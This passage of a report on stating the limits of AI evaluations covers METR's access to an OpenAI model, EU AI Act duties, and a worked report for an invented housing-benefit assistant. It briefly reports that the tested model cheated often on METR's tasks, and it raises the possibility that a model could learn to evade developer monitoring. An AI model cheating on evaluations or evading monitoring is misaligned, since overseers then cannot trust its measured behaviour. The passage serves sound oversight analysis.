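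Readers can therefore conclude that the model cheated often in METR's set-up, and that METR could not determine the model's time horizon from its tasks. They cannot use the 11.3-hour figure to rank the model against others. They also cannot use the results to predict how often it will cheat elsewhere, because METR thinks the prompts and task wording also affect the rate. The findings apply only to the version METR tested, not to the August version in ChatGPT.

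### The assessor's access and independence

In its report, METR is unusually open about the terms of its work. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, another version that METR calls "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

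METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review would check for confidential information and not for unwelcome conclusions, and the review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can use these details to decide how much weight to give the report, and they could not have learned about OpenAI's power of approval from the word "independent" alone.

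Assessors cannot verify some claims just by sending prompts to a model. METR found an OpenAI model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would have to ask whether it had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers this impossible to settle with traditional pre-release tests, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

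In an embedded assessment, the assessor works inside the developer's organisation for a time, reads internal logs and incident reports, and talks to the staff who run the monitoring. This lets the assessor test more claims, but it also makes the assessor more dependent on the developer's cooperation. The report should state which records the assessor could search freely and which the staff selected, how long the assessor was there, who paid for the assessment, and whether the assessor could publish without permission. If the assessor finds no serious incidents in 50 logs that the developer picked, the result applies only to those 50 logs.

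### Legal duties to state limits

The EU's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions for use must describe the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that testing supports, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions.

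Like the Act's other high-risk duties, both articles begin to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Mukundan and colleagues contrast such duties with NIST's recommendations on validity, which are voluntary. The duties fall on the provider, but neither article expressly requires it to list untested conditions. A provider could describe every circumstance it knows of without saying whether it tested the system in Bengali, for example.

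Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's external-validity requirement is in Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter. Even if the city's supplier has signed the code, the supplier's evidence of external validity concerns the model and the risks that the code covers. Under Mukundan and colleagues' proposal, the supplier would provide evidence of the model's capabilities and known limitations, and the city would justify relying on the model for housing benefit.

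### Limits that restrict use

Statements of limits may have little effect if nobody reads them. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts on evaluation, some of whom said that policymakers lack the time and technical background to read reports closely. Long lists of exclusions can also protect the assessor more than the public. Adding another "not assessed" takes no work and makes the assessor harder to blame when something goes wrong.

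Requiring a reason for each "not assessed" entry makes the label harder to abuse. Testing how the housing assistant handles 100 questions with a missing fact would take only about eight hours of grading, so an assessor who skipped it should explain why. A summary at the top helps busy readers, but neither measure helps residents, who will probably never see the report.

Mukundan and colleagues reply that limits should determine what an institution may do. They warn that a limitation recorded only in technical documentation may barely affect how people use a system, so restrictions must also appear in its interface and in staff procedures. Their Validity Case ends in one of four findings, each with its own consequence. This report adds the examples from housing.

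| Finding | Consequence | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "The assistant is trustworthy" |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | "Residents will understand what they are owed" |
| The evidence supports a bounded use | Permit only that use, with enforceable restrictions and monitoring | Answers to complete questions in English |
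| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | The assistant gives tenants an outdated deadline |

If the report does not support using the system in Portuguese, the city can have the web page send Portuguese speakers to an adviser. This protects them without requiring them to read anything, provided the page recognises the language and an adviser is available. The restriction also gives the city a reason to pay for the missing test, because it must staff the telephone line until somebody runs it.

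The Validity Case is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say its effectiveness needs empirical study. They also warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Someone with the authority to suspend the system has to act on the template's contents.

### A completed report for the housing-benefit assistant

Suppose the city's press office drafts this paragraph about the invented assistant:

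> Independent experts have confirmed that our housing-benefit assistant is safe and nearly 99% accurate in five languages. It never gives seriously wrong advice, and it withstood a week of attacks by security specialists. As with any AI system, results may vary.

Each sentence has some basis in the tests. But "nearly 99% in five languages" is an average that hides the Somali result, and "never" turns a sample without severe errors into a guarantee. The attackers had only two goals. "Independent" omits that the city paid for the work, and the last sentence is a general disclaimer. The assessor's version reads:

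> This report concerns answers to residents' questions about housing benefit. Between 9 March and 24 April 2026, we tested configuration HB-1, whose full record is attached. Housing advisers wrote 600 questions in English, and speakers of Spanish, Polish, Bengali and Somali prepared 299 in each of those languages. Every question contained the facts needed to answer it. In English, 1.0% of answers were materially wrong (95% interval 0.4% to 2.2%), compared with 8.0% in Somali (5% to 12%). We found no severe errors, which puts the rate below 0.5% in English and below 1% in each other language, at 95% confidence for each language separately. We did not assess questions with missing facts, or whether residents understand the answers. The results therefore support a trial with 300 tenants, in which an adviser checks each tenant's conclusions before the tenant acts. They do not yet support an open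 release. The city chose and paid us. We had the system prompt, the documents and the same service that residents will use, but no access to the model's weights. The city could correct factual errors in our draft but could not change our conclusions. This report expires on 1 July 2026, when a new reporting deadline takes effect, or earlier if the model version or any other benefit rule changes. It also expires if HB-1 changes in any other way that the table does not permit. The city's head of digital services is responsible for withdrawing it.

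The table completes the report. Its last column tells staff what to do during the trial.

| Condition | Label | Evidence or assumption | During the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Established | 6 of 600 materially wrong (0.4% to 2.2%); no severe errors | Answer |
| Spanish | Established | 5 of 299 materially wrong (0.5% to 3.9%); no severe errors | Answer |
| Polish | Established | 4 of 299 materially wrong (0.4% to 3.4%); no severe errors | Answer |
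| Bengali | Established | 12 of 299 materially wrong (about 2% to 7%); no severe errors | Answer |
| Somali | Established | 24 of 299 materially wrong (5% to 12%); no severe errors | Refer to an adviser |
| Other languages | Not assessed | No speakers available to grade answers | Refer to an adviser |
| Missing facts; residents' understanding | Not assessed | Left to the trial, which will measure both | Adviser checks every outcome |
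| "Use a warm, friendly tone" added to the system prompt | Established in English only | 9 of 600 materially wrong (0.7% to 2.8%); no severe errors | Allowed for English |
| "Keep answers under 80 words" added | Established in English only | 21 of 600 materially wrong (2.2% to 5.3%); one severe error | Not allowed |
| New telephone number or opening hours in the prompt | Argued | Assumes no effect on answers about the benefit; city reruns 100 stored questions | Allowed if the results hold |
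| Parking documents added to the March collection | Argued | Assumes the search never returns them for benefit questions; city repeats the 600 searches | Allowed if none appears |
| Amended benefit rules | Not assessed | No amended rules existed during the tests | Stop; new report needed |
| Same model version from another data centre | Argued | Assumes an identical set-up; city compares answers to stored prompts | Allowed if the answers match |
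| Later model version | Not assessed | Not available during the tests | Stop; new report needed |
| Ordinary weekday traffic | Argued | Assumes load affects waiting time only; city compares answers at busy and quiet times | Answer |
| Document search not working | Established | 60 of 300 materially wrong (16% to 25%) | Switch the assistant off |
| Hostile users | Established for the April test only | Three testers failed at two stated goals in 120 hours | Keep residents' files out of the assistant's reach |
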